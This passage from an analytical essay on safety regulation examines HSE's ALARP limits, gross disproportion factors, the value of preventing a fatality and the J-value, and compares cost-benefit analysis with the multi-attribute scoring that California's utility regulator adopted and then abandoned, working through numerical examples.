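The other defect appears even when everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose a dangerous job employs ten people full time, each with a yearly risk of death of 2 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 2/1,000, or 0.02 a year. The employer then replaces them with twenty people who each work half the hours. Each now faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths is 20 × 1/1,000, or 0.02 a year. Only the first arrangement exceeds the limit, although both have the same expected number of deaths.

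The change could even increase the expected number of deaths. If part-time workers have less practice and the danger per hour rises by 20%, the expected number rises to 0.024 a year, which is higher than under the arrangement that breached the limit. The employer can still comply by spreading the hours over 25 people, which keeps each one's risk at 0.96 in 1,000.

A limit on total expected deaths would treat the groups of ten and twenty alike. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a paper for a risk consultancy, says that organisations rarely, if ever, set one. He notes that the measure does not show how often accidents of different sizes would happen, and that judging designs by it tends to favour the one with the fewest staff. HSE's societal limit does not help either, because these workers might die one at a time in falls.

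HSE replies that the upper limit serves a different purpose from the cost test. It says its approach to unacceptable risks is based on equity, meaning that no individual should have to bear too much, while below the limit it mainly balances costs and benefits. On this view the two groups of workers differ in how much risk each person bears. Over 40 years, someone who faces a risk of 2 in 1,000 a year has a 7.7% chance of dying from the job, compared with 3.9% for someone who faces 1 in 1,000. A person who cares about fairness as well as the number of deaths has a reason to prefer the second arrangement. Treating the groups differently is therefore not inconsistent in the strict sense, because the rule takes each person's share of the risk into account.

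The reply works less well if the employer can satisfy the limit without protecting anyone. A part-time worker may take a second job at an identical plant and face a total risk of 2 in 1,000 again, while each employer calculates only 1 in 1,000. Ireland's Commission for Energy Regulation has tried to prevent this by refusing to accept a risk that falls below the upper limit solely because of a work pattern that differs from a commonly used one. An employer who introduces a half-time rota just to meet the limit would fail this test, but one in an industry where half-time work is normal might pass with the same risk and the same number of deaths. Rimington and colleagues, by contrast, list shorter periods of exposure among the legitimate ways of bringing a risk below the limit.

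HSE also replies that its limits are guides, and Rimington and colleagues say that regulators do not use them for precise control. An inspector therefore need not demand closure of the plant near the gas release just because an estimate has moved from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000. Treating the limit as a guide removes the sudden change in the operator's duties, but it also removes the definite answer that the limit appeared to give. Two inspectors with the same estimate could disagree about whether the operator may cite cost.

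Such cases are probably uncommon. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", and Lewis finds the worker limit lenient for most oil, gas and petrochemical facilities. He calculates that a person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights in a year to reach that limit, and reports that companies often set targets for new plants of between 1 and 3 in 10,000. The rarity of these cases reduces the harm done by an arbitrary boundary, but it also means that the limits settle few disputes. Most are left to the cost test and its unsettled factor.

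Without an upper limit, however, the cost test could leave an individual in great danger. Suppose a lone maintenance worker faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100, and a measure costing £1 million a year would halve it. The measure would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, worth £10,000. Its cost would be 100 times its benefit, so the employer could refuse it even if the test required spending up to 10 times the benefit. Under HSE's limit, the job could not normally continue at that risk. Aven and Vinnem's broad sense of cost-effectiveness might allow an analyst to count fairness as a benefit of the measure. But someone would still have to judge that protecting this worker from so unequal a share of the risk was worth £1 million a year, and no one could derive that judgement or the limit from accident statistics.

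## Attempts to derive a disproportion factor from economics

Under standard welfare economics, a safety measure is worth buying only if its benefits cover its cost, so a disproportion factor above 1 is not justified. Economists measure the benefit by what the people at risk would pay for the extra safety. Suppose a railway could spend £1 million on a measure that its passengers value at £200,000. If the railway gave the passengers £300,000 in cash instead, they would be better off than with the measure, and the railway would spend £700,000 less. Anyone who wants to make the railway buy the measure has to show that £200,000 understates the benefit, or that the factor serves some purpose besides weighing cost against benefit.

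Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the conflict between this rule and the requirement of gross disproportion. They give two practical reasons for the requirement. It makes a firm less likely to succeed in avoiding a measure by overstating the cost, and it gives the firm a reason to look for the cheapest way of achieving the improvement, or to redesign the plant.

Suppose a measure would cost £150,000 and bring a benefit of £200,000, but the firm claims it would cost £600,000. A factor of 1 would let the firm avoid the measure, while a factor of 4 would require it, because even the claimed cost is only three times the benefit. But a factor of 4 would also make an honest firm whose measure really costs £600,000 spend that much for a benefit of £200,000. The right factor depends on how often firms exaggerate and by how much, and a regulator who could check the costs would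 not need one. HSE can hardly use this argument to defend its own numbers, since its circular on major hazards assumes uninflated costs.

The argument about redesign is stronger. With a factor of 1, a firm that knows only the £600,000 method can decline to install it and stop looking, even if a £150,000 method exists. With a factor of 4, the firm must install something, so it saves money by finding the cheaper method. To derive a factor from this argument, a regulator would need to know how much firms could save by searching harder.

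### Aversion to financial loss

People buy insurance even though the premium exceeds the expected loss, and the same caution might seem to justify spending more on safety than its expected benefit. Economists describe this caution with a coefficient of risk aversion, ε, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer. At ε = 0 every pound is worth the same. At ε = 1 an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and at ε = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

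Michael Spackman, a former Treasury economist, worked out the effect in a report for HSE. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, takes an owner with assets of £10 million who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £5 million. The expected loss is £5,000. At ε = 1 the utility of wealth, meaning the satisfaction it brings, is its logarithm. The most the owner would pay to remove the risk, m, therefore satisfies

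ln(10,000,000 − m) = 0.999 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.001 × ln(5,000,000)

This gives an m of £6,929, or 1.39 times the expected loss. The multiplier is 1.17 at ε = 0.5 and 2.00 at ε = 2.

The disproportion factor also depends on how much of the owner's wealth is at stake. Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, give the example of a company worth £10 billion and two risks, each with an expected loss of £9.5 million. The company would pay 1.04 times the expected loss to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of losing £0.95 billion, but 3.8 times to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £9.5 billion.

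Spackman objects that only people have utility functions of this kind. In Spackman's view, a government can absorb such losses and should go by expected values, while a company may well fear bankruptcy but would not express that fear in a formula. Thomas and Jones reply that decision theorists have long treated any organisation with a single interest as an individual, and that actuaries treat insurers the same way. An analyst can indeed write down a utility function for a company, but that does not mean the law should use one. The factor would then be larger for a small company than for a large one with an identical plant, and HSE treats ability to pay as irrelevant.

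The multiplier also applies to the owner's money, not to deaths. An owner who fears losing the plant has reason to value the damage a measure would avoid more highly, and HSE already lets the duty holder subtract avoided damage from the measure's cost. The people at risk are cautious too, but the VPF already reflects their caution because it measures what they would pay to reduce their risk, so a regulator who multiplies the VPF for that reason counts their caution twice.

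Thomas, Jones and Boyle also tried to find the largest reasonable value of ε, which would have put a ceiling on the multiplier. They divided the utility gained from a protective measure by the utility of the starting assets. The ratio was practically zero when ε was above about 1.2, and they concluded that a decision maker with such a high ε could no longer tell good options from bad. Spackman repeated part of the calculation with assets in millions of pounds instead of pounds. At ε = 1.5, losing half of £10 million then reduces the owner's utility by 19% instead of 0.013%. Thomas and Jones answer that the proper unit is the smallest sum that makes a perceptible difference to an average adult, about £1. This fixes the ratio, but it is hard to see why the smallest sum a person notices should determine how a £10 billion company treats a nuclear accident.

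### Baseline risk, dread and multiple deaths

An economist might defend HSE's preference for a factor that rises with the risk by arguing that people already in danger value extra safety more highly. Standard theory does predict such an effect. Suppose that a person has a chance p of dying this year, gets utility U(w) from wealth w if alive, and gets nothing from money left behind. The expected utility is (1 − p) × U(w). For a small reduction in risk, the most the person would pay per unit of risk removed is

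U(w) / [(1 − p) × U′(w)]

where U′(w) is the utility of an extra pound. This is the person's own VPF. It rises with p because money matters less to someone who is less likely to be alive to spend it. But at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 it is only 0.1% higher than at a negligible risk, and only a yearly risk of 90% would multiply it by ten.

The model therefore justifies raising the factor from 1 to only 1.001 at HSE's limit for workers, far below the 10 in the circular on major hazards. Real people may respond to high risks more strongly than the model implies, and surveys could establish whether they do. Spackman lists baseline risk among the considerations that might justify a different VPF, and an analyst with evidence of a stronger response would raise the VPF for the people concerned. A factor that also rose with the risk would count the same preference twice. Fairness is a separate reason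 to protect people at high risk, but the upper limit already serves that purpose.

The VPF should also reflect dread of a particular kind of death, provided that people would pay more to avoid it. HSE has long doubled the VPF for cancer, though Spackman finds the reason unclear. Officials may believe that people would pay more to avoid cancer, or fear exceptional criticism of government over such deaths, or want a rough allowance for the illness before death. But death often comes long after exposure to the carcinogen, which should lower the value. Doubling a basic VPF of £2 million gives £4 million, and a factor of 10 then requires spending of up to £40 million per death prevented. If the regulator chose 10 partly because people dread the hazard, it has counted dread twice.

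HSE has paid for research on these preferences, including *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007). According to Spackman, one part of the study asked people how they regard different causes of sudden death when their own safety is at stake. Another asked them, as citizens, about deaths after prolonged pain, the victim's age and who was to blame. He thinks the evidence in general suggests that people's aversion to premature death depends little on how it happens. In focus groups, for example, people would pay similar amounts to reduce road and rail risks. The official VPF had long been higher for rail than for road, but in 2003 the government set the two equal.

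Spackman presumes that HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people because they have more political impact, but this impact need not depend on the number of deaths. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but had huge political and commercial consequences. A disproportion factor cannot capture these, because any factor multiplied by zero deaths is zero, but an analyst can estimate the expected losses and add them to the benefit of the safety measure. More ordinary costs can be added in the same way. The Ministry of Defence's appraisal guide notes that the cost of training replacements for highly skilled staff could raise the value of preventing a death from around £1 million to several million.

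In 2008 guidance quoted by Spackman, Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board went further and told duty holders to ignore societal concern when deciding what is reasonably practicable. It defined societal concern as public anxiety, which may not match the true level of risk. A railway company may still spend more to protect its reputation, but the Board regards this as a commercial decision.

### Errors in the price of a death

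A factor might also compensate for a VPF that is too low. Thomas and Waddington (2019) report in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* that the British figure comes from a 1997 survey of 167 people. The researchers, who included Jones-Lee and Susan Chilton, interpreted the answers with their own "two-injury chained method". Chained methods ask people to value a non-fatal injury in money and then to trade that injury against a risk of death. Thomas and Waddington argue that the survey's own data show the method to be invalid, and the researchers have published two defences. Spackman reports that the figure had never been significantly contentious among government departments, though he accepts that almost any survey of this kind faces serious difficulties. Few of the participants in the dispute are disinterested, since the researchers are defending their own method and Thomas developed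 a rival one.

A weak survey does not by itself justify a factor above 1, because a small sample may produce a VPF that is too high as easily as one that is too low. If critics can show that the VPF is too low, the government should raise it. A factor could make up the shortfall, but it would overcorrect if it stayed after the VPF was raised. Suppose the VPF is £2 million but should be £4 million, and the regulator applies a factor of 2. If the government later raises the VPF to £4 million and the factor stays, duty holders must spend up to £8 million per death prevented.

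### The life-quality index and the J-value

Philip Thomas and his colleagues first published their alternative, the J-value (J for "judgement"), in 2006. It balances the cost of a measure against the life expectancy that people gain from it, using a life-quality index that Canadian researchers developed in the 1990s. Thomas and Waddington (2017), in *Validating the J-value safety assessment tool against pan-national data*, write the index as

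Q = G^(1 − ε) × X

Here Q is life quality, G is yearly income per person, ε is risk aversion, and X is average remaining life expectancy, with later years counting for less if the analyst discounts them. They use national income per head for G so that a rich person's safety is worth no more than a poor person's.

Thomas and his colleagues infer ε from how people divide their time between work and leisure. Let w be the fraction of life that people spend working, and let q = 1 − ε. Income is proportional to w and leisure to 1 − w, so life quality is proportional to w^q × (1 − w). If people choose w to maximise this, then q = w / (1 − w). The first papers used w = 1/8, which gives q = 1/7 and an ε of about 0.86. A later version divides this ratio by labour's share of national output, 0.546. With w = 0.091 for the UK, q is then 0.183 and ε is about 0.82.

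The spending limit follows from asking how much income people could give up, every year for the rest of their lives, without lowering Q. If δG is the yearly payment and δX the gain in life expectancy, Q stays the same when

δX / X = (1 − ε) × δG / G

A group of M people should therefore pay at most this much a year:

M × G × δX / [(1 − ε) × X]

J is the actual yearly cost divided by this maximum. A measure is justified if J is 1 or less.

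The index can set the ALARP boundary directly. Suppose that fire engineers are considering sprinklers for a block of flats with 200 residents, who have an average of 40 years left to live. The sprinklers would add 0.004 years, about a day and a half, to each resident's life expectancy. With an income of £30,000 per head and an ε of 0.82, the limit is 200 × £30,000 × (0.004 / 40) / (1 − 0.82), or about £3,300 a year. The owner would have to install sprinklers that cost £3,000 a year but could refuse them at £4,000. Because the rule has no separate disproportion factor, nobody would need to argue about the word "gross".

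In the example, the £1 million measure reduces the annual risk to each of ten people by 1 in 2,000 for 20 years. If each has 40 years left to live at the start, this adds about 0.3 years to each person's life expectancy. When most of the cost comes at the beginning, Thomas and his colleagues recommend spreading it over the years without interest. Over 40 years, the ten people could then pay at most £500,000 in total, so J is 2 and the measure fails. Since the measure prevents 0.1 deaths, the limit is £5 million per death prevented, which is equivalent to applying a factor of 2.5 to a VPF of £2 million.

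This result depends heavily on ε, because the limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − ε).

| ε | Most that the ten people should pay | J for the £1 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | £257,000 | 3.9 |
| 0.82 | £500,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | £600,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | £900,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | £1.8 million | 0.6 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 0 |

Thomas, Jones and Boyle obtained the value of 0.65 in their work on the limits to risk aversion. They noticed that it would roughly halve their usual value for a life, £2.5 million, and bring it close to the official VPF. They inferred that the J-value may have "a disproportion factor of roughly two built into it", and said that this needed further study. If they are right, a regulator who applied a factor of 2 to a J-value would be using the same factor twice.

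Spackman argues that the true ε is above 1, where the index breaks down. Estimates from income tax schedules average about 1.4 across developed countries, and a study of six happiness surveys gives 1.26. He favours 1.5 or a little more. Thomas and Jones respond that the Treasury replaced 1.5 with 1.0 in 2002, and that their range of 0.82 to 0.85 is within 20% of the Treasury's figure. This defence is weak because the J-value limit doubles as ε rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and grows without bound as ε approaches 1. At the Treasury's figure, the index therefore implies that people should give up any amount of income for any gain in life expectancy.

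The absurd result at ε = 1 arises because the index assumes that life quality is zero when income is zero, so that living without any income is no better than being dead. One could instead assume that life is better than death only above an income of £1,000 a year, and measure utility from that point. For someone with an income of £30,000, the value of an extra year of life at ε = 0.82 would then fall from about £167,000 to £76,000, and at ε = 1 it would be £102,000 instead of infinite. At ε = 0.82, the limit for the £1 million measure would drop from £500,000 to about £229,000, close to the £200,000 that the ordinary VPF gives. Thomas and Waddington call the J-value objective because it uses economic and actuarial statistics, but no such statistic shows the income at which life stops being worth living.

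### The dispute between the J-value's authors and its critics

Spackman praises the first J-value papers for publicising how differently regulators value a life, but says an analyst could make the same comparison with an ordinary cost per death prevented. He complains that the formula hides the VPF it implies, which he puts at two to three times the transport ministry's figure at the time. He also questions the assumptions about work and leisure, because many people cannot choose their hours, many spend much of their time away from work caring for others, and some value work for its own sake.

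Spackman objects in principle to valuing a life as the sum of its remaining years. A machine is worth the value of its future services because its owner loses them if it is destroyed, but when a person dies, in his view, nobody is left to miss the years they would have enjoyed. People may fear death mainly because of the grief and hardship it would cause their families. This fear would probably be greatest in middle age, when they have the most dependants, rather than shrinking steadily with their remaining years.

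Thomas and Jones found an awkward precedent. In 2007 Spackman, Jones-Lee and the economist Graham Loomes had recommended to HSE a model in which

VPF = α × D^β

where D is a person's remaining life expectancy in days, α is a positive constant, and β lies between 0 and 1. In that model, too, the value of preventing a death depends on how much life is left. This undermines the objection in principle, but it does not support the J-value's particular numbers, since α can make the VPF as large or as small as the evidence requires.

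Thomas and Jones also point out that Spackman omitted eight of their papers on radiation. If an accident exposes someone at 40 to radiation that causes a fatal cancer at 70, the VPF gives that death the same value as an immediate one. The J-value counts only the years of life lost after 70, which is an advantage when harm comes decades after exposure. However, economists can also adjust a VPF for delay, as Spackman's list of possible adjustments allows. With either method, the correction for delay belongs in the valuation.

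In *Valuing safety*, Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017) take up the criticism that the J-value is too narrow because it considers only life expectancy. They ask whether a person of 40 would rather halve this year's risk of death, about 14 in 10,000, or the risk of death at 80 if they live that long, about 660 in 10,000. They calculate that halving the later risk adds about six times as much life expectancy.

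In their 2019 reply, Thomas and Waddington accuse them of ignoring cost. The later reduction in risk is about 40 times larger and would cost much more to achieve, so the J-value would favour acting now. It would also favour acting now if the two reductions were the same size. According to the life tables in the reply, a risk reduction of about 6 in 10,000 adds nearly ten days of life expectancy at age 40 but little more than one day at age 80.

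This does not answer Jones-Lee and Chilton's question, which was about what a person would prefer, not what a reduction would cost. If both reductions cost the same, the J-value favours the later one, because it counts only the expected gain in years. Many people might still prefer to be safer this year. Only evidence about their preferences can settle the matter, and the J-value is meant to avoid relying on such evidence.

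They offer national statistics instead. If people everywhere spend a constant share of income on extending life, and spend until J equals 1, life expectancy should rise in proportion to G^(1 − ε). Thomas and Waddington (2017) compare this prediction with data for 180 countries, leaving 18 outliers out of the final fit. They report a very good match without discounting and a worse one as the discount rate rises. But if every country spent twice as much as the J-value allows, the curve would have the same general form, with an exponent half as large. The data can therefore show that J is 1 only if ε is known from another source, and the two sides dispute ε.

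### The case for a factor of 1

In a footnote, Spackman thinks it would be better if HSE "quietly retired" the gross disproportion requirement. He says outside experts consider it outdated now that economists value safety by people's own preferences, and that the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee condemned it in 2006. He makes an exception for hazards whose wider consequences justify unusually high spending, though he would prefer analysts to identify those consequences and cost them where they can.

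The British government has since received similar advice about nuclear regulation. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a study of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, suggests refining the regulator's guidance on SFAIRP and gross disproportion. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce called for "a radical reset" of nuclear regulation in a report with 47 recommendations. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, Nail (2025) singles out one recommendation that relates to the gross disproportion test and says it has important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

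HSE left the disproportion factor open, and economic theory does not establish a particular value above 1, such as 2, 3 or 10. If a regulator prices a death according to what people would pay to reduce the risk, adjusts that price for the hazard and adds the wider costs of an accident, the factor should start at 1. A higher factor could still discourage firms from exaggerating costs or encourage them to find cheaper designs, but its size would depend on evidence about how firms behave. It might also allow for uncertainty about the probability of an accident, which a more accurate price for a death would not reduce.

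## Cost-benefit analysis against multi-attribute utility

Asquith told mine owners to weigh risk against sacrifice but did not specify a unit for the comparison. Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) expresses everything in money, while multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT) combines separate scores for each effect. French, Atherton and Bedford (1999) compare the two methods in *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making*. If both are legitimate ways to apply Asquith's test but give different results for the same safety measure, the test gives two answers.

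An analyst using MAUT first lists the effects that matter, called attributes, and chooses a range for each, from the worst level under consideration to the best. The overall score of an option is

U = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, such as deaths or pounds spent. The function uᵢ turns that level into a score, from 0 at the worst end of the range to 1 at the best. The weight wᵢ sets how much a move across the whole range counts, and the weights add to 1. The analyst recommends the option with the highest U, or the highest expected U if outcomes are uncertain.

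Suppose the company scores the £1 million measure that prevents 0.1 deaths on straight-line scales, with a range of one death for safety and £10 million for cost. Installing the measure raises the safety score by 0.1 and lowers the cost score by 0.1. If the company weights safety and cost equally, the weighted gain and loss are both 0.05, so it has no reason to prefer either option. If it weights safety at 0.2 and cost at 0.8, the gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.08, so it declines the measure.

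### The price inside the weights

Nobody in that example put a price on a death, but the weights and ranges contain one:

price per death = (weight on deaths / range of deaths) / (weight on cost / range of cost)

Equal weights imply a value of £10 million per death prevented, which is exactly what the measure costs per death prevented. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 imply a value of £2.5 million.

The price depends on the ranges as much as on the weights. If the company keeps equal weights but widens the cost range from £10 million to £50 million, the price rises to £50 million per death, although nobody has changed their mind about safety. Assessors therefore have to set the weights by comparing specific changes, such as going from one death to none and going from £10 million spent to nothing spent. An assessor who gives safety a weight of 0.7 because "safety comes first" has not made this comparison,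 and may be surprised by the resulting price.

MAUT also handles gross disproportion differently. With linear scores, it requires spending up to the price per death prevented that the weights imply, so it agrees with the CBA version of ALARP whenever that price equals the disproportion factor times the VPF. At a VPF of £2 million, equal weights in the example imply a price of £10 million and so a factor of 5, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 imply a factor of 1.25. But the weights alone don't show how much of the £10 million reflects the value of preventing a death and how much reflects the legal preference for safety. If the people setting the weights have already favoured safety, and a regulator then demands gross disproportion between the scores, that preference counts twice.

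CBA keeps the value of a life separate from the disproportion factor, but a regulator can still choose one to offset the other. Haine (2015), in *Staff White Paper on As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP)*, written for California's utility regulator, expects a regulator to choose them together, so that an error in one tends to cancel an error in the other. He concludes that using the same value for every company and every risk matters far more than getting the value right. This is correct if a measure only prevents deaths, since a VPF of £2 million with a factor of 5 and a VPF of £1 million with a factor of 10 both give a spending limit of £10 million per death prevented. It is wrong if the measure has other benefits. Suppose the £1 million measure also prevents £400,000 of damage to neighbours' property. Its safety benefit is worth £200,000 at the higher VPF and £100,000 at the lower,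 so the spending limit is 5 × (£200,000 + £400,000), or £3 million, with the first pair of numbers and 10 × (£100,000 + £400,000), or £5 million, with the second.

A more important difference is who decides how much safety is worth. In British CBA the government sets the value, using a survey of the public. In MAUT the weights usually come from the decision maker, which under ALARP may be a company weighing its neighbours' safety against its own money. Two companies with identical plants can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths, partly because they would make decisions more consistent.

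An inspector might use neither method and simply judge the case as a whole. In *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observe that ALARP as HSE presents it and monetary CBA seem to lie at opposite extremes of decision-making, with ALARP at the qualitative, holistic end. As their title suggests, the two are closer than they seem. Holistic judgements still imply a price per death prevented, although it may be too vague for a single case to reveal. An inspector who requires a measure costing £6 million per death prevented but excuses one costing £14 million has shown that the most he would require lies between those figures. If he then excuses a measure costing £4 million per death prevented at a similar plant, no single price fits his decisions. Either he has been inconsistent or he was counting something besides deaths and money, which he should be able to name.

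### California's change of method

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides what the state's large electricity and gas companies may charge, and therefore how much safety their customers pay for. In November 2013 it began looking for a systematic way to judge safety spending. Its staff proposed ALARP, but the CPUC adopted a multi-attribute score and later replaced that with cost-benefit analysis.

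In December 2015, Haine proposed tolerability limits like Britain's, with a cost test for risks between them. He rejected the simpler option of applying a high disproportion factor to every risk, because it would force companies to spend money on risks that are already very small and would not capture society's greater aversion to accidents that kill many people. But he found that both British nuclear guidance and the US Army Corps of Engineers gave only a range of 2 to 10 for the factor. He conceded that, without a definite number, one could argue that ALARP would be no better than the existing disputes over rates. At a workshop that month, some participants feared that ALARP would raise bills. Haine replied that it could lower them, because it also sets a point at which a company may stop spending. The regulator neither approved nor disapproved his paper.

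In August 2016 the regulator ordered the companies to test a multi-attribute approach instead. CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) then made a "multi-attribute value function" compulsory. Each company chose ranges for deaths, power cuts, financial losses and any other attributes, converted each to a score from 0 to 100, and set the weights, with at least 40% on safety. It then divided each measure's reduction in the total score by the measure's cost to see which reduced risk most cheaply.

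The 40% minimum weight on safety did little to limit the price a company could implicitly put on a death, because that price also depends on the ranges used for safety and money. If a company puts 40% on safety and 60% on money, ranges of 1,000 deaths and $1 billion imply a price of about $670,000 per death, while ranges of ten deaths and $10 billion imply about $670 million. Both comply with the rule. In *Comparing the MAVF and RSE with the proposed Cost-benefit framework*, written for consultants advising the regulator, Henrion (2022) suggests that whoever set the minimum may not have understood how weights and ranges interact. He thinks a minimum price per death would have been easier to understand and apply.

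Henrion calculated the dollar value per death implied by the companies' submissions. Southern California Edison gave 50% of the weight to a range of 100 deaths and 25% to a range of $5 billion, which implies $100 million per death. The other three companies' submissions also implied $100 million, although one of these figures is an average because that company's value varied. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death.

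This gap was one of the regulator's reasons for abandoning the method on 15 December 2022. CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) notes that such a high price made some measures look more beneficial than they otherwise would. The companies may have had different incentives from a British duty holder. A chemical company that sets its own weights saves money by choosing a low price for a death, whereas California's companies were asking to recover their spending from customers.

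The scores also ranked measures without showing whether any was worth its cost. A measure that removes 0.95 points of risk for $100 million is better than one that removes 0.5 points for the same money, but either might not be worth $100 million. The regulator therefore told the companies to calculate the dollar value of a measure's benefits and divide it by the cost. This ratio is the inverse of the cost-benefit ratio in the ALARP test, so a higher number favours the measure. Companies must value each death prevented at the Department of Transportation's figure, or justify a different figure within a federal health department's range, which was $5.4 million to $17.5 million for 2021.

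Southern California Edison opposed the change, arguing that putting a specific value on life raised ethical issues and that the change was unnecessary because anyone could convert the old scores into cost-benefit ratios. These objections conflict, because the scores can be converted only if they already contain a value for a life. The CPUC answered the ethical objection in much the same way, saying that the old method valued deaths implicitly and that a dollar figure makes the valuation explicit.

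The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, supported CBA but saw one advantage in the old multi-attribute method, which let companies include effects that nobody had priced. The method did allow this, but a company that weights such an effect alongside financial losses has implicitly priced it. For example, the regulator's staff could find no standard dollar value for interruptions to gas supply, and proposed that each company use the price implied by its latest multi-attribute scores. According to Henrion, that price was $3,833 per gas meter for Southern California Gas but $1,917 for its sister company, San Diego Gas & Electric. The staff's proposal would therefore have carried the old, inconsistent weights into the new method.

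An illustrative measure from Henrion shows how the change affects verdicts. It costs $100 million and prevents one death, 40 million customer-minutes of power cuts and $50 million of financial losses. At the prices implied by Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) scores, these benefits are worth $100 million, $40 million and $50 million, or $190 million in total. Pricing the death at $11.8 million reduces the total to $101.8 million, so the measure still just passes. If it cost $120 million, it would pass comfortably at the old price but fail at the new one. Only the change in price causes this reversal, so PG&E could have obtained the same result by keeping multi-attribute scoring and adjusting its weights to imply $11.8 million per death.

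The regulator's 2022 decision requires companies to rank measures by the ratio, but lets them depart from the ranking if they explain why, for reasons such as labour shortages or doubts about the model. The regulator later became stricter about burying power lines to prevent wildfires. According to Energy Central (2025), a December 2025 resolution limits the undergrounding programme to projects whose benefits at least equal their costs. The £1 million measure, which ALARP makes compulsory at a disproportion factor of 5, would fail that test.

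The argument has since moved to other parts of the calculation. CPUC's *Staff White Paper on Benefit-Cost Ratio Methodology* (2026) examines the baseline, the situation with which the analyst compares a project, and calls such choices "high-stakes decisions that can systematically influence investment outcomes". For example, suppose wildfires from a power line would cause $100 million of harm if nobody did anything. Trimming trees would prevent $60 million of that harm, and burying the line would prevent $95 million. If burying the line costs $50 million, its benefit-cost ratio is 1.9 when the baseline is doing nothing, but 0.7 when the baseline is a line whose trees the company already trims. The staff propose a consistent incremental baseline for all wildfire projects.

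They also examine whether to add savings on maintenance to a project's benefits or subtract them from its costs. For example, a project might cost $100 million, prevent $90 million of harm and save $40 million on maintenance. Its benefit-cost ratio is 1.3 if the savings count as a benefit and 1.5 if they reduce the cost. The choice can change how a company ranks its projects, but it cannot move a project across the threshold of 1.

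With a disproportion factor above 1, the choice between subtracting a saving from the cost and adding it to the benefit can change the verdict. Suppose a £1 million measure has a safety benefit of £200,000 and also saves £300,000 on maintenance. Subtracting the saving from the cost gives a cost-benefit ratio of £700,000 / £200,000, or 3.5. Adding it to the benefit gives £1 million / £500,000, or 2. At a factor of 3, the duty holder may refuse the measure under the first calculation but must install it under the second. HSE normally requires the subtraction. But if the plant itself serves safety, as a hazardous waste treatment plant does, HSE says duty holders might need to count the avoided cost of restoring it as a benefit. HSE acknowledges that this can bias the result in favour of safety, because the factor multiplies every benefit.

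### Curved scales and extreme accidents

Southern California Edison and the two sister companies wanted the regulator to decide, before changing the method, how much extra weight to give rare but very large disasters. The regulator postponed the decision. The question matters to the choice between CBA and MAUT because, as Henrion shows, the methods are mathematically equivalent only if the scores are linear and both use the same prices.

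PG&E scored deaths on a nonlinear scale, so each death between the tenth and the hundredth counted ten times as much as the first. It scored financial losses the same way, so each dollar also counted for more in expensive accidents. The dollar value of a death therefore depended on what else happened in the accident. The first death was worth about $100 million if financial losses were below $5 million, but only $10 million if they exceeded $500 million. In an accident with more than ten deaths and small financial losses, one more death was worth almost $1 billion. A company may reasonably give more weight to its hundredth death than its first, but it is much harder to explain why saving a life should be worth less because the same fire also destroys $500 million of property.

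Henrion's remedy is to convert all effects into dollars at fixed prices and then apply a single curve to the total. This lets an analyst express aversion to large disasters within CBA while keeping the value of a death relative to property the same in every accident.

A single curve applied to the total loss also takes account of whether losses occur together. Suppose one plant has an even chance of an accident causing a death and £10 million of damage, and otherwise suffers no loss. Another has an even chance of a death only, and otherwise suffers £10 million of damage only. The additive formula for U gives both plants the same expected score, however curved the separate scales are, because both have the same chance of a death and the same chance of damage. Someone who thinks it is worse for the two losses to occur together needs a different formula or a curve applied to the total.

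With curved scores, the order of calculation also matters. Henrion reports that the companies simulated a distribution of possible outcomes but averaged it before applying the scoring function. This makes no difference with straight-line scores. But if there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100 people, which is the top of PG&E's range and scores 100, the correct expected score is 1% of 100, or 1. Averaging first turns the accident into one expected death, which scores about 0.1 on PG&E's curve. The shortcut therefore removes almost all the extra weight that the curve was meant to give to disasters.

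Aven (2017), in *On some foundational issues related to cost-benefit and risk*, considers CBA when the consequences could be extreme. He reports wide agreement that decision makers need to look beyond expected values, but finds that the argument for doing so is not straightforward. Switching from CBA to MAUT does not address this concern by itself, because expected utility also requires probabilities. Suppose two plants each expect a £1 million measure to prevent 0.1 deaths. One bases its estimate on long experience and the other on a model that nobody has been able to check. If both analysts use the same probabilities and consequences, CBA gives the two measures the same ratio and MAUT gives them the same score.

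Assessors can consider such doubts in a stage after the calculation. *A note on the layered approach for implementing ALARP* (Abrahamsen, Selvik and Abrahamsen, 2017) examines a procedure that starts with a crude analysis, continues with a more detailed one, and ends with an assessment of other issues, including uncertainties. The last stage can take into account whether an estimate rests on long experience or an unchecked model. But without a rule for how much doubt justifies how much spending, two assessors can agree that the measure's ratio is 5 and that the model is weak, yet disagree about whether the second plant must install it.

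## How the calculation method changes the answer for one plant

Two assessors who accept the same risk model and put the same monetary value on preventing a death still have to calculate a disproportion factor and decide which parts of the plant and which measures to assess together. Several published exercises allow us to vary only these choices while keeping the facts of a case the same.

### Three formulas for the same chlorine tanks

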